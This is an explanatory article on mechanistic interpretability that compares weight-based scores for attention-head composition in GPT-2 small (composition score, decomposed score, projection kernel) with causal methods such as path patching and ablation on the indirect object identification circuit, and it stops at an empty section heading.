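# Predicting interactions between attention heads: weight-based scores compared with causal intervention

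## How one attention head can affect another

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer predicts what comes next in a text, using units called attention heads to carry information from one place in the text to another. A head in a later layer can use what an earlier head has carried. Finding out which earlier heads affect which later ones is a large part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover the algorithms inside a trained network.

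Researchers can look for these links by multiplying the weight matrices of two heads and scoring the product, which requires no text. They can also run the model on chosen prompts, alter the signal that passes between the heads, and measure what changes. The two methods can rank the same pairs of heads quite differently. Writing down exactly what one head adds to another helps explain why.

### The residual stream and a head's two matrices

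A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token position. In OpenAI's GPT-2 small, the usual test case in this field, each vector has 768 entries. Each layer uses these vectors to compute a result, which it adds back to them. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one component adds stays there unless a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 7 can directly use information that a head in layer 3 added.

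GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. Each layer also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position independently of the others. Heads are usually labeled by layer and then head, both counted from zero, so 8.10 is head 10 of layer 8. Pairing each head with every head in a later layer gives 9,504 pairs. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) scored all of them from the model's weights.

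A head has four weight matrices. The query, key and value matrices each shrink a 768-entry vector to 64 entries, and the output matrix expands 64 entries back to 768. At a position q, the head works as follows:

1. It computes a query from the vector at q and a key from the vector at every position s up to and including q. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by √64 = 8, is the attention score between q and s.
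2. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. A(q,s) is the weight that position q puts on position s.
3. It computes a value from the vector at each s, averages the values using the weights, expands the average to 768 entries and adds it to the residual stream at q.

The query and key matrices act only through their product, and so do the output and value matrices. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe a head by two combined matrices, QK and OV:

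$$W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

With these, and leaving constant offsets aside, the score and the output become

$$\text{score}(q,s) = \frac{x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad \text{output}(q) = \sum_s A(q,s)\, W_{OV}\, x_s$$

where x is the vector that the head reads at a position. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from there. Both are 768 by 768, but everything has to pass through 64 numbers on the way, so their rank is at most 64. A head's output can vary along only 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and each of its inputs is sensitive to only 64. Two heads can thus in principle work side by side in the same stream and never touch each other's signals.

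### Query, key and value composition

In a pair of attention heads, the sender is the earlier head and the receiver is the later one. The sender's output can enter the receiver's query, key or value. Elhage and colleagues call these cases query, key and value composition. An edge is the direct connection from a sender to one of these three receiver inputs.

The standard example of key composition is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define this type of head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. It attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and it raises the model's score for that token. If a text has contained "Harry Potter" and now reads "Harry", an induction head attends to "Potter" and raises its score. The word "Potter" doesn't record what came before it, so the induction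 head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies into each position some information about the token before it. The induction head builds its keys from that information, so the key at "Potter" matches a query from the second "Harry". Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, later identified concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words rather than single tokens.

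*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes how query composition can also produce this behaviour. The sender attends from the current token to an earlier copy of it and retrieves that copy's position. The receiver uses that position to form its query and attends to the next position.

Value composition changes what the receiver moves, whereas query and key composition change where it attends. For example, when two previous-token heads act in succession, the sender copies information one token forward and the receiver copies the result one token further, so the information arrives from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call such a combination a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern and OV matrix.

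### What the sender contributes

Before a head reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by a measure of their spread, and applies a learned scaling and shift. Elhage and colleagues point out that every step except the division is a fixed operation that can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The divisor depends on the whole vector, including the part that the sender wrote. The formulas below hold each divisor at its value in the run under study and omit it from the notation. GPT-2 also adds constant offsets, or biases, to its queries, keys and values. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) absorbs the query and key biases into a slightly larger QK matrix by appending a 1 to every vector, which leaves the form of the result unchanged.

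Let 1 mark the sender and 2 the receiver. Write x_t for the vector that the sender reads at position t, and x_q for the vector that the receiver reads at position q. At position s the sender adds the sum over t of A₁(s,t) W_OV⁽¹⁾ x_t to the stream. The vector that the receiver later reads at s is a sum with this as one of its terms, and the receiver's score is linear in that vector. The sender's key-side contribution to the receiver's score between q and s is therefore

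$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{64}} \sum_t A_1(s,t)\; x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, x_t$$

On the query side, the relevant output is the one that the sender wrote at q, and x_s is what the receiver reads at s:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{64}} \sum_t A_1(q,t)\; x_t^{\top}\, \big(W_{OV}^{(1)}\big)^{\top} W_{QK}^{(2)}\, x_s$$

On the value side, the contribution is a vector, the part of the receiver's output at q that came from the sender:

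$$\sum_s \sum_t A_2(q,s)\, A_1(s,t)\; W_{OV}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, x_t$$

Yamagiwa and colleagues derive the same products in matrix form, ignoring layer normalisation and the MLPs. Their expansion also shows that when the sender writes at both q and s, the score contains a term that combines its outputs at the two positions. Adding the key-side and query-side contributions as written here counts that term twice. The value-side formula takes the receiver's attention A₂ as given, although the sender may have influenced it.

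The ingredients are the same each time. The sender's attention, A₁, fixes which positions it copies from. The vectors are whatever the model holds at those positions on this particular text. The matrix product is a property of the two heads, and it alone stays the same from one text to the next. (The value side has the receiver's attention as an extra factor.)

An induction head makes the key-side formula concrete. If its sender puts all its attention on the previous token, the sum over t collapses to a single term, and the contribution is

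$$\frac{1}{8}\; x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, x_{s-1}$$

The pair works only if the matrix product makes this value large when the tokens at q and s−1 are the same. A large value is not enough, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. If a sender raises the receiver's score equally at every position, the attention weights don't change. Raising the score at a single position by 2 multiplies the ratio of that position's attention weight to any other's by e², or about 7.4.

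The methods differ in which of these factors they use. A weight score such as the composition score uses only the matrix product, whose size it compares with the sizes of the two matrices. An intervention keeps the weights fixed and either removes the signal that the formula describes or, as in path patching, replaces it with its value from another prompt. Methods that combine weights with activations evaluate the whole formula on an actual text.

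All of this concerns the direct path. Heads and MLPs in the layers between the sender and receiver can also read the sender's output and write something derived from it, which the receiver then reads through their terms in the sum.

### Possible links, active links and links that matter

People use the word "interaction" for at least three claims, and the formula helps to keep them apart.

Two heads could communicate if the sender writes along directions that the receiver reads, so that the product of their weight matrices is not close to zero. Whether they could communicate depends only on the weights, not on any particular text.

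The claim that a signal passes on a particular input is stronger, because it requires the sender to attend to the right positions and the vectors there to lie along directions that the matrix product amplifies. A pair with a large product may carry almost no signal on a given prompt if no vector in the prompt points in such a direction, while the signal can be substantial even with a modest product if the relevant vectors are long.

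A still stronger claim is that the signal matters for the output. A signal can reach the receiver and make no difference, for instance because another head supplies the same information or because a later component cancels the receiver's output. Franco and Crovella explain that most earlier heads write at least something into the directions that any given later head reads for its queries or keys, and that without interventions it is unclear which of these contributions matter to the model's function. A link is a functional interaction if altering it changes the receiver's behaviour or the model's output on stated inputs. The claim is limited to those inputs, since the same link may have no effect on other text.

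### The indirect object identification task

To compare methods, researchers need a case where it is already known which heads affect which. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) provided the most widely used one in *Interpretability in the Wild*, using a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They mainly measured the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored the right name higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

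The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 per cent accuracy for the same model. The two percentages need not conflict, because Wang and colleagues checked only which of the two names the model ranked higher.

Working backwards from the output, mostly by path patching, Wang and colleagues arrived at a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example | Main destination of the output |
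|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "and" | Keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | Attend from the second "John" to the first | Values of the inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "and" | Values of the inhibition heads |
| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Attend from the last token to the second "John" | Queries of the name movers |
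| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy it | The model's prediction |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend like name movers but lower the score of the name | The model's prediction |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone | The model's prediction |

Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 fit their classes only loosely, and Wang and colleagues found that these heads act through the inhibition heads' keys. Their class membership is open to some dispute, and Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced 0.10 with 0.5 when they recomputed the scores for duplicate token heads.

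In the example, the duplicate token and induction heads both detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before and where. The inhibition heads (called S-inhibition heads in the original, where S is the subject, "John") carry this information to the last token, "to". There it enters the name movers' queries and turns their attention away from "John", which leaves "Mary" as the name to copy. The inhibition heads mainly pass the name movers information about position. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting the inhibition heads' outputs from prompts with altered names or word order into the original run. Reversing the position information changed the logit difference more than twice as much as reversing the information about which name to avoid.

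The circuit thus contains each kind of composition, and Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) draw their test pairs from it in *Talking Heads*. For example, duplicate token head 3.0 feeds the values of inhibition head 7.9, which feeds the queries of name mover head 9.9.

The circuit is a good but incomplete answer key. When Wang and colleagues set every head outside it to an average output, the model kept 87 per cent of its logit difference. But when they knocked out all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because the backup name movers took over. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The full model evidently can do the task in ways that the 26 heads do not account for, so a high weight score for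 a pair outside the circuit is not necessarily a mistake.

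## The case for reading head interactions from the weights

The IOI circuit describes what 26 heads do on one kind of prompt. Studying them on other text requires new prompts and a new measure of success. Reading the weights requires neither, because the matrix product that links two heads is the same for every text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the goal as being able "to read a neural network the way we read a computer program". It treats the weights as the natural place to start because they give the direct effect of one unit on another in every context.

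A fixed product supports a kind of claim that no collection of prompts can. Take a sender that feeds a receiver's keys, and leave biases aside. With the learned scaling folded into the weights, layer normalisation gives every vector that a head reads a length of about √768, or 27.7. The sender's attention weights sum to one. Its contribution to the receiver's score therefore cannot exceed

$$\frac{\sqrt{768}\cdot\sqrt{768}}{8}\cdot\frac{m}{c} = 96\,\frac{m}{c}$$

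where m is the largest factor by which the matrix product can stretch any vector, and c is the divisor in the receiver's layer normalisation at the key's position. If m is close enough to zero, the sender cannot directly steer the receiver through its keys on any text, including text that nobody has thought to try.

Weight-based scores can also cover every pair of heads. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs with three receiver inputs each, which makes 28,512 edges. A researcher can score all of them without first deciding which behaviour matters, and may find links that nobody was looking for.

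### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues introduced the usual measure, the composition score:

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\lVert R\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}$$

R is the receiver's matrix, which is its QK matrix for key composition, the transpose of that matrix for query composition, and its OV matrix for value composition. The Frobenius norm, written with a subscript F, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Yamagiwa and colleagues interpret it more intuitively as the typical (root-mean-square) length of the output when the inputs are spread evenly over all directions. The score ranges from 0, when R maps everything the sender writes to zero, to 1. Multiplying all of a head's weights by a constant does not change the score.

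To see what counts as a high score, it helps to take each matrix apart. The singular value decomposition writes a head's matrix as a sum of 64 components:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each component measures how much of the input lies along the direction v, multiplies that amount by the singular value σ, and writes the result along the direction u. All these directions have length one. The 64 directions that a matrix reads are perpendicular to one another, and so are the 64 that it writes. Let the sender write along directions u_j with singular values σ_j, and let the receiver's matrix R read along directions v_i with singular values r_i. As Yamagiwa and colleagues show, the composition score then satisfies

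$$\text{CS}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_i^2\, \sigma_j^2\, (v_i \cdot u_j)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2 \; \sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

This is a weighted average of the squared cosines between each direction the sender writes and each direction the receiver reads. The strongest directions get the most weight.

The random level follows from this. The squared cosines between any direction and the 768 perpendicular axes of the residual stream add up to one, so the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/768. A pair of unrelated heads should therefore score about 1/√768, or 0.036, whatever their singular values are.

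So zero is the wrong baseline. By default, Elhage and colleagues subtract the score they measure for random matrices of the same shapes, and they note that most heads in their two-layer model compose much less than random matrices would. A score below the random level means that what the sender writes overlaps less with what the receiver reads than would be expected by chance. This makes sense if space in the residual stream is scarce. They expect it to be, because halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

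Scoring every edge takes little compute because the matrices have low rank. For a key edge, the product has four factors: the receiver's query and key matrices, then the sender's output and value matrices. Multiplying the middle two first gives a 64 by 64 matrix and takes about 3 million multiplications, compared with about 450 million for two full 768 by 768 matrices. The norm then needs only more 64 by 64 products, so computing all 28,512 scores takes seconds on an ordinary computer.

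Such shortcuts can introduce errors. Moving the last factor of a product to the front leaves its nonzero eigenvalues unchanged but can change its Frobenius norm. Elhage and colleagues later discovered that their software had reordered the factors, which distorted the scores in their original diagram. The corrected diagram shows more composition, so their remark about the random level, which predates the correction, deserves some caution.

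The composition score measures only size, not whether a sender draws the receiver's attention towards a token or away from it. The same matrices can help determine which. For the induction heads in their small model, Elhage and colleagues extended the product to run from tokens to tokens and found that its eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive, as one would expect of a matrix that matches a token with an earlier copy of itself. They point out that a large norm does not guarantee positive eigenvalues.

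### Narrow channels and the decomposed score

A pair of heads can have a perfect line of communication and still get a low composition score. Suppose that each head has 64 equal singular values. One direction that the sender writes coincides exactly with one that the receiver reads, and all the others are perpendicular. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations of directions, all with the same weight. One has a squared cosine of 1 and the rest have 0, so the score is

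$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4096}} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016$$

This score is less than half the random level. Letting the other 63 directions of each head point at random would be more realistic, and raises the score to 0.039, 8 per cent above the random level.

If real heads were otherwise random, an excess of 8 per cent would be easy to detect, because the scores of head pairs would vary by only about 0.0004, according to an approximation that Yamagiwa and colleagues derive for random subspaces. But trained heads differ for many reasons besides the link in question. Merullo and colleagues first tried the ordinary composition score on GPT-2 small and found it too noisy to use, because heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than arbitrary ones.

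Their remedy is the decomposed composition score, which treats each of the sender's components as a small head of its own:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of the sender's OV matrix.
2. Take one component, σ_j u_j v_jᵀ, which is a matrix of rank one.
3. Compute the composition score between this component and the receiver's matrix.
4. Repeat for all 64 components and look for any that stand out.

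Because a component writes along a single direction, its score simplifies to

$$\text{CS}_j = \frac{\lVert R\, u_j \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert_F}$$

In the example, the shared component scores 1/8 = 0.125, three and a half times the random level. The random level for a component is still 0.036, though the scores spread more widely around it, by about 0.003 when the receiver's singular values are equal.

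The square of the ordinary score is the average of the squared component scores, weighted by σ_j². With 64 components of equal weight, one that stands out has only 1/64 of the weight, so the ordinary score can easily miss a narrow channel.

Merullo and colleagues label components by adding a third number, again counted from zero, so 8.6.2 is the third-largest component of inhibition head 8.6. Its score with name mover head 9.9 is five standard deviations above the average for the components of 8.6. They also split both heads into components and score each pair by the absolute cosine between the direction one component writes and the direction the other reads. Two components of duplicate token head 3.0 have unusually high scores with 7.9.6, a component of an inhibition head. Because 7.9.6 is the seventh-largest component of its head, they would have missed it if they had looked only at the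 largest ones.

Decomposition increases the number of scores for GPT-2 small from 28,512 to 1.8 million, so more of them will be high by chance. The sender's singular value also cancels out of the formula, so a component can score highly even if the head barely uses it.

Looking for outlying components also helps only where the channel between heads is narrow. Merullo and colleagues found none between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, their example of key composition. One possible reason is that induction requires more information. An inhibition head can do much of its job by signalling "first name" or "second name", which takes only one direction, whereas an induction head needs information about which of some 50,000 tokens came before. That information probably takes up many directions, so a different measure may suit wide channels better.

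### The projection kernel

Another objection, from Yamagiwa and colleagues, is that the composition score weights directions by their singular values, so a few strong directions can dominate it. They propose ignoring the singular values and measuring how much the space the sender writes to overlaps with the space the receiver reads from.

The columns of the sender's output matrix span a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and the rows of the receiver's query, key or value matrix span another. To compare them, find the direction in one and the direction in the other that form the smallest possible angle. This is the first principal angle. Then find the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and continue until there are 64 angles. The projection kernel is the sum of their squared cosines:

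$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The kernel ranges from 0, for perpendicular subspaces, to 64, for identical ones. If both subspaces are spanned by axes from the same perpendicular set, the kernel is the number of axes they share. Computing it doesn't require finding the angles. If the columns of U and U′ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the kernel is the squared Frobenius norm of UᵀU′. This is a sum of 64 × 64 squared cosines, each 1/768 on average for random subspaces, so the kernel's mean for random subspaces is 64²/768 ≈ 5.3.

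With 64 equal singular values in each head, the measures compare as follows.

| Directions of the two heads | Composition score | Score of a shared component | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 0.036 | none shared | 5.3 |
| One shared, the rest perpendicular | 0.016 | 0.125 | 1 |
| One shared, the rest random | 0.039 | 0.125 | 6.2 |
| All 64 shared | 0.125 | 0.125 | 64 |

Like the composition score, the projection kernel gives a low score to pairs of heads that interact through only a few dimensions. When the singular values are equal, the composition score is the square root of the kernel, divided by 64, so the two rank pairs in the same order.

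The composition score and the kernel give conflicting results when the singular values are unequal. For example, two heads might each have one singular value of 10 and 63 singular values of 1. If their strongest directions coincide and all other directions are perpendicular, the composition score is 0.61 and the kernel is 1. If the 63 weak directions coincide instead, and the strong ones are perpendicular to everything, the composition score is 0.049 and the kernel is 63.

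Which answer is better depends on what the singular values mean. A large singular value may mark a direction the model relies on, so discarding the value could lose evidence. But a direction with a modest singular value can still carry an important signal if the relevant vectors are long. The kernel treats all directions alike, so it can also count directions that a head hardly uses. Yamagiwa and colleagues confirmed that all the attention matrices in GPT-2 small have rank 64, but a few singular values are close to zero, and some heads' output matrices concentrate on noticeably fewer directions.

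The kernel also leaves out half of the weights. For a query edge, it uses the sender's output matrix and the receiver's query matrix, but not the sender's value matrix or the receiver's key matrix. It therefore doesn't capture what the sender reads or what the receiver compares its query with.

Over all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures largely agree. Yamagiwa and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 for the three kinds of edge. Among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of that drop is an artefact, because selecting pairs that score high on either measure tends to weaken the correlation between the two. Still, the choice of measure matters a good deal to people screening for links, since they look mainly at the top-ranked pairs.

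The best evidence that these overlaps are not due to chance comes from comparing different types of weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed the kernel for all 16 ways of pairing one head's query, key, value or output matrix with another's, and compared each distribution with the one for random subspaces. Pairings that correspond to composition, in which an earlier head's output matrix is paired with a later head's query, key or value matrix, differed strongly from random. So did pairings of the same type and pairings of queries with keys. Most of the others, such as an earlier head's value matrix with a later head's output matrix, were much closer to random. Training evidently shapes the weights through which heads can pass information to each other. However, the random distribution is too narrow to use as a significance test, because even the pairing closest to it had a noticeably different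 spread.

### Rescaled weights and newer models

A model's weights can be rewritten in several ways without changing its outputs, for example by folding the scaling of layer normalisation into the neighbouring matrices. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the top query, key and value edges in GPT-2 small under each score, 20 of each type, before and after folding in this scaling and centring the output weights. The projection kernel kept 57 of its 60 edges, while the composition score kept 16, only one of them a query edge.

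TransformerLens, a popular library in this field, for years made these changes by default when it loaded a model, but current versions do not. Two people who score "the weights of GPT-2 small" may therefore be using different numbers. The folded weights seem the better choice for the composition score, since the formulas for what one head contributes to another assume them. If so, the score's sensitivity to these changes is partly a reason to avoid the raw weights.

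Comparing scores between layers also requires care. In GPT-2 small, the norms of the QK matrices shrink with depth and those of the OV matrices grow. The value-composition score tends to be lower for pairs of heads whose matrices have large norms (rank correlation −0.39), even though the score is divided by the norms to remove differences of scale.

Two alternative definitions of composition have their own limitations. Counting the dimensions of the sender's output that survive multiplication by the receiver's matrix would almost always give all 64 for trained heads, since learned directions are hardly ever exactly perpendicular. The other alternative changes the denominator. Two heads with equal singular values and identical subspaces currently score only 0.125, as the table shows. Dividing instead by the largest norm the product could have, given the two sets of singular values, would raise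 their score to 1. This makes the scale easier to read, but a narrow channel would still be diluted.

Many newer models encode position by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on the tokens' positions. Their heads have no single QK matrix, because the effective matrix changes with the distance between the two tokens. Merullo and colleagues list as a limitation that they cannot compute their query and key scores for such models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a separate QK matrix for each distance. The projection kernel avoids the problem, because rotating the 64 entries of a query does not change which directions of the residual stream the query matrix reads. Another common design has several heads share one set of key and value weights. A sending head then has the same kernel value with the keys of every head in the group, so the kernel cannot be used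 to identify which of those heads it affects through their keys.

### What proponents claim about causes

The case for weight scores doesn't require a high score to prove that one head influences another. Elhage and colleagues use the product of two layers' weights to describe how much the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote, which is a claim about how the layers are connected. When they saw no significant value composition in their two-layer model, they checked with an ablation rather than rely on the low scores, because many links that are negligible individually could still matter together.

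Merullo and colleagues conclude that the weights alone can predict interactions that others had found by experiment. They report recovering a large part of the IOI circuit "without running the model", although their search began from a component of a known inhibition head. They say they cannot yet tell from the weights what a head does, and they treat a channel's causal role as something to verify. In one test, they set a single singular value of an inhibition head to zero and ran the edited model on IOI prompts. Removing the highest-scoring component generally reduced the name mover's preference for attending to the right name by 7 to 14 per cent, but it had little effect for head 7.3.

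Merullo and colleagues also screened the weights for new links into name mover 9.9. The highest score belonged to 8.3.0, a component of a head outside the IOI circuit. Deleting it barely affected the IOI task. On web text, head 8.3 often seemed to attend to words that could plausibly come next, so they built sentences to test this. The head put about 35 per cent of its attention on an earlier noun when the verb suited it, as "reading" suits "book", compared with 5 per cent when the verb did not. When they added a multiple of 8.3.0's output direction to the residual stream, the attention of 9.9 to the words that 8.3 had picked out rose from 9 to 12 per cent on average, but not consistently. Screening the weights thus identified a link that no IOI experiment would have suggested, but the evidence that the link has any effect is still weak.

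Yamagiwa and colleagues also make modest claims about function, noting that the projection kernel cannot capture relationships between particular tokens and does not directly identify what a head does. At one point they say that a larger kernel means the receiver's query takes in more of the sender's output, but a measure without magnitudes cannot establish this. They used the kernel as a guide to their main discovery. Head 4.7 overlapped with so many earlier and later heads that they suspected it simply attends to its own position and passes on what it finds there. Its attention patterns confirmed that it attends to its own position. It remains unclear whether later heads need 4.7 to pass this information on, because the residual stream already carries it forward by itself.

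## The case for establishing head interactions by intervention

Whether later heads need head 4.7 to pass information on depends on what would happen without it. A researcher can test this by subtracting 4.7's output from what a later head reads and checking whether that head's behavior, or the model's prediction, changes. Many researchers think that only altering the signal in this way can show an interaction between two heads, because they take an interaction to be the difference that altering the signal makes.

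In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for using intervention to study single heads. A head may attend strongly to the right token while a later layer overrides its output, and a head with diffuse attention may carry a signal that is necessary for the model's output. Only replacing the head's output tests whether the model depends on it. Links between heads need at least as much caution, since a large product of their weight matrices may carry no signal on a given prompt, and a signal that does arrive may change nothing. Running the altered model removes the need to rule out these possibilities separately, because the result includes the effects of the softmax, the layer normalisation and the later layers.

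Intervention also measures effects in interpretable units, unlike composition scores, where a value of 0.05 has no fixed meaning. A fall of 1 in the logit difference, for example, cuts the odds of "Mary" against "John" by a factor of e, or about 2.7. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) propose scores that need no intervention, but they describe intervention as the way researchers currently establish interactions, and they test their own scores against ablations.

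### Path patching a single edge

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate one connection at a time. Suppose the question is whether inhibition head 8.10 affects name mover 9.9 through its query. The clean prompt is the usual one about John and Mary. The counterfactual prompt has the same form but three unrelated names, for example "Alice and Tom went to the store. Sarah gave a drink to", so no name repeats and neither of the first two is the right answer. The procedure is as follows:

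1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the clean prompt again, replacing 8.10's output with its value from the counterfactual prompt. Hold every other head at its clean output, so that no head in between can pass the change on.
3. Record the query that 9.9 computes in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, inserting only the recorded query into 9.9. Everything after 9.9 responds as it normally would.
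5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unaltered clean run.

Let δ be the change in 8.10's output at the last token, q, between the clean and counterfactual prompts. If the MLPs and the divisor in layer normalisation also stay fixed, the receiver's score for position s changes by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{64}}\; \delta^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, x_s, \qquad \delta = W_{OV}^{(1)} \Big( \sum_t A_1'(q,t)\, x_t' - \sum_t A_1(q,t)\, x_t \Big)$$

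where the primes mark values from the counterfactual prompt. This is the query-side contribution again, with the sender's attention and vectors swapped for those of another prompt and the matrix product left alone.

If 8.10 writes the same thing on both prompts, δ is zero and so is the measured effect, however large the matrix product. Path patching therefore tests only the part of the signal that differs between the prompts. A head that signals to the name movers that the next token should be a name could go undetected here, since both prompts call for one. Nanda makes the same point in *Attribution Patching* about a pair of prompts that differ only in who gives away a bag. Comparing these prompts shows how information about the giver moves through the model, but not how the model identifies the task.

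Researchers can also do the replacement in reverse, inserting clean signals into a run on the counterfactual prompt. A large effect then shows that the signal is enough to restore the behaviour, which Nanda considers much stronger evidence than showing that losing the signal impairs it.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method from one edge to any set of paths between input and output. They treat each path as if it had its own copy of the input. The paths that a hypothesis calls important receive the clean prompt, and all the others receive the counterfactual one. If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly move. They measure success by

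$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean change when only the unimportant paths are altered}}{\text{mean change when all paths are altered}}$$

This turns a list of individual links into a single claim that an experiment can reject. However, the list can explain a high proportion of the behaviour and still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components combined by majority vote. Any set of paths that includes a majority of them explains 100 per cent of the behaviour, even if it omits others that also contribute to the vote.

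### Results for the inhibition heads

Wang and colleagues patched the route from each earlier head to the name movers' queries and averaged the effects over more than 200 pairs of prompts. The four inhibition heads stood out because patching any of them significantly lowered the logit difference. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

These experiments altered the queries of all the name movers together. The four inhibition heads and three name movers form 12 pairs, and the result does not show how much each pair contributes. A claim about the pair 8.10 and 9.9 requires a run that alters only 9.9's query, as in the procedure above.

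Some of the most informative results were negative. Wang and colleagues found no head with a significant effect through the inhibition heads' queries. They also found none with a significant effect through the induction heads' queries at the second "John", even though Olsson and colleagues had described a form of induction in GPT-2 that uses query composition. Two previous-token heads did have significant effects through the induction heads' keys. Path patching thus distinguished between two mechanisms that could have produced the same attention pattern.

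Wang and colleagues separated position information from name information by replacing the whole output of all four inhibition heads at once, so the effects could spread by any route. The average logit difference was 3.55 without replacement and changed as follows:

| Information about which name to avoid | Original position information | Reversed position information |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
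| From a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing both kinds of information almost exactly reversed the model's preference. Wang and colleagues then went one step further back, to the duplicate token and induction heads. Altering the position information in those heads' outputs produced at least 88 per cent of the drop seen with the inhibition heads, while changing only the name produced less than 8 per cent. This evidence shows what information a link carries as well as how strong the link is, whereas a composition score gives each edge a single value, whatever information it carries.

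### Zero, mean and resampled replacements

Edge ablation follows the same logic as path patching but doesn't need a matched counterfactual prompt. The researcher removes the sender's signal from one receiver input, or replaces it with an average. Chen and colleagues used a broader version on the Pythia models. They subtracted a component's output from the inputs to either all later attention layers or all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text.

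Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a sender's output. Later heads may rely on the sender's average output as a constant offset, and removing that offset can cause damage unrelated to the information in the signal. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used means instead. A mean keeps whatever is constant across the prompts and removes what varies, so the choice of prompts matters. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve the information that a name has been repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three different names, separately for each sentence template.

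A mean, like zero, may be a vector that the model never produces. Chan and colleagues (2022) object to both for this reason and argue for taking the replacement from another prompt. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, also prefer replacements from other prompts, because more projects have used them. But in one of their own tests, on two tiny transformers that implement known algorithms, their search recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros and performed poorly with replacements from other prompts.

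The choice of replacement also affects the size of the effect. Suppose a sender writes +v when the first name repeats and −v when the second does, both cases are equally common, and the output responds in proportion. On a prompt where the sender writes +v, replacing the signal with zero or with the mean has some effect c. Replacing it with the signal from a random prompt has no effect half the time and an effect of 2c the other half. Replacing it with the signal from a counterfactual prompt that reverses the names always has an effect of 2c. The table of logit differences shows a similar pattern in practice, with information from a random name lowering the logit difference by 1.10 and reversed information lowering it by 1.78.

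The choice of intervention can change which heads appear to matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 42-", which the model completes with a number 88.1 per cent of the time. Adding random noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered this rate to 82.5 per cent, and adding it to the input of head 6.1 lowered it to 83.9 per cent. Replacing the original number with another one left the rate at about 88 per cent for both heads. They suggest that these heads help the model recognise that the text contains a number, which noise disrupts but a different number does not. If so, both results are correct, because the two experiments test different things.

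### Direct routes, indirect routes and attention patterns

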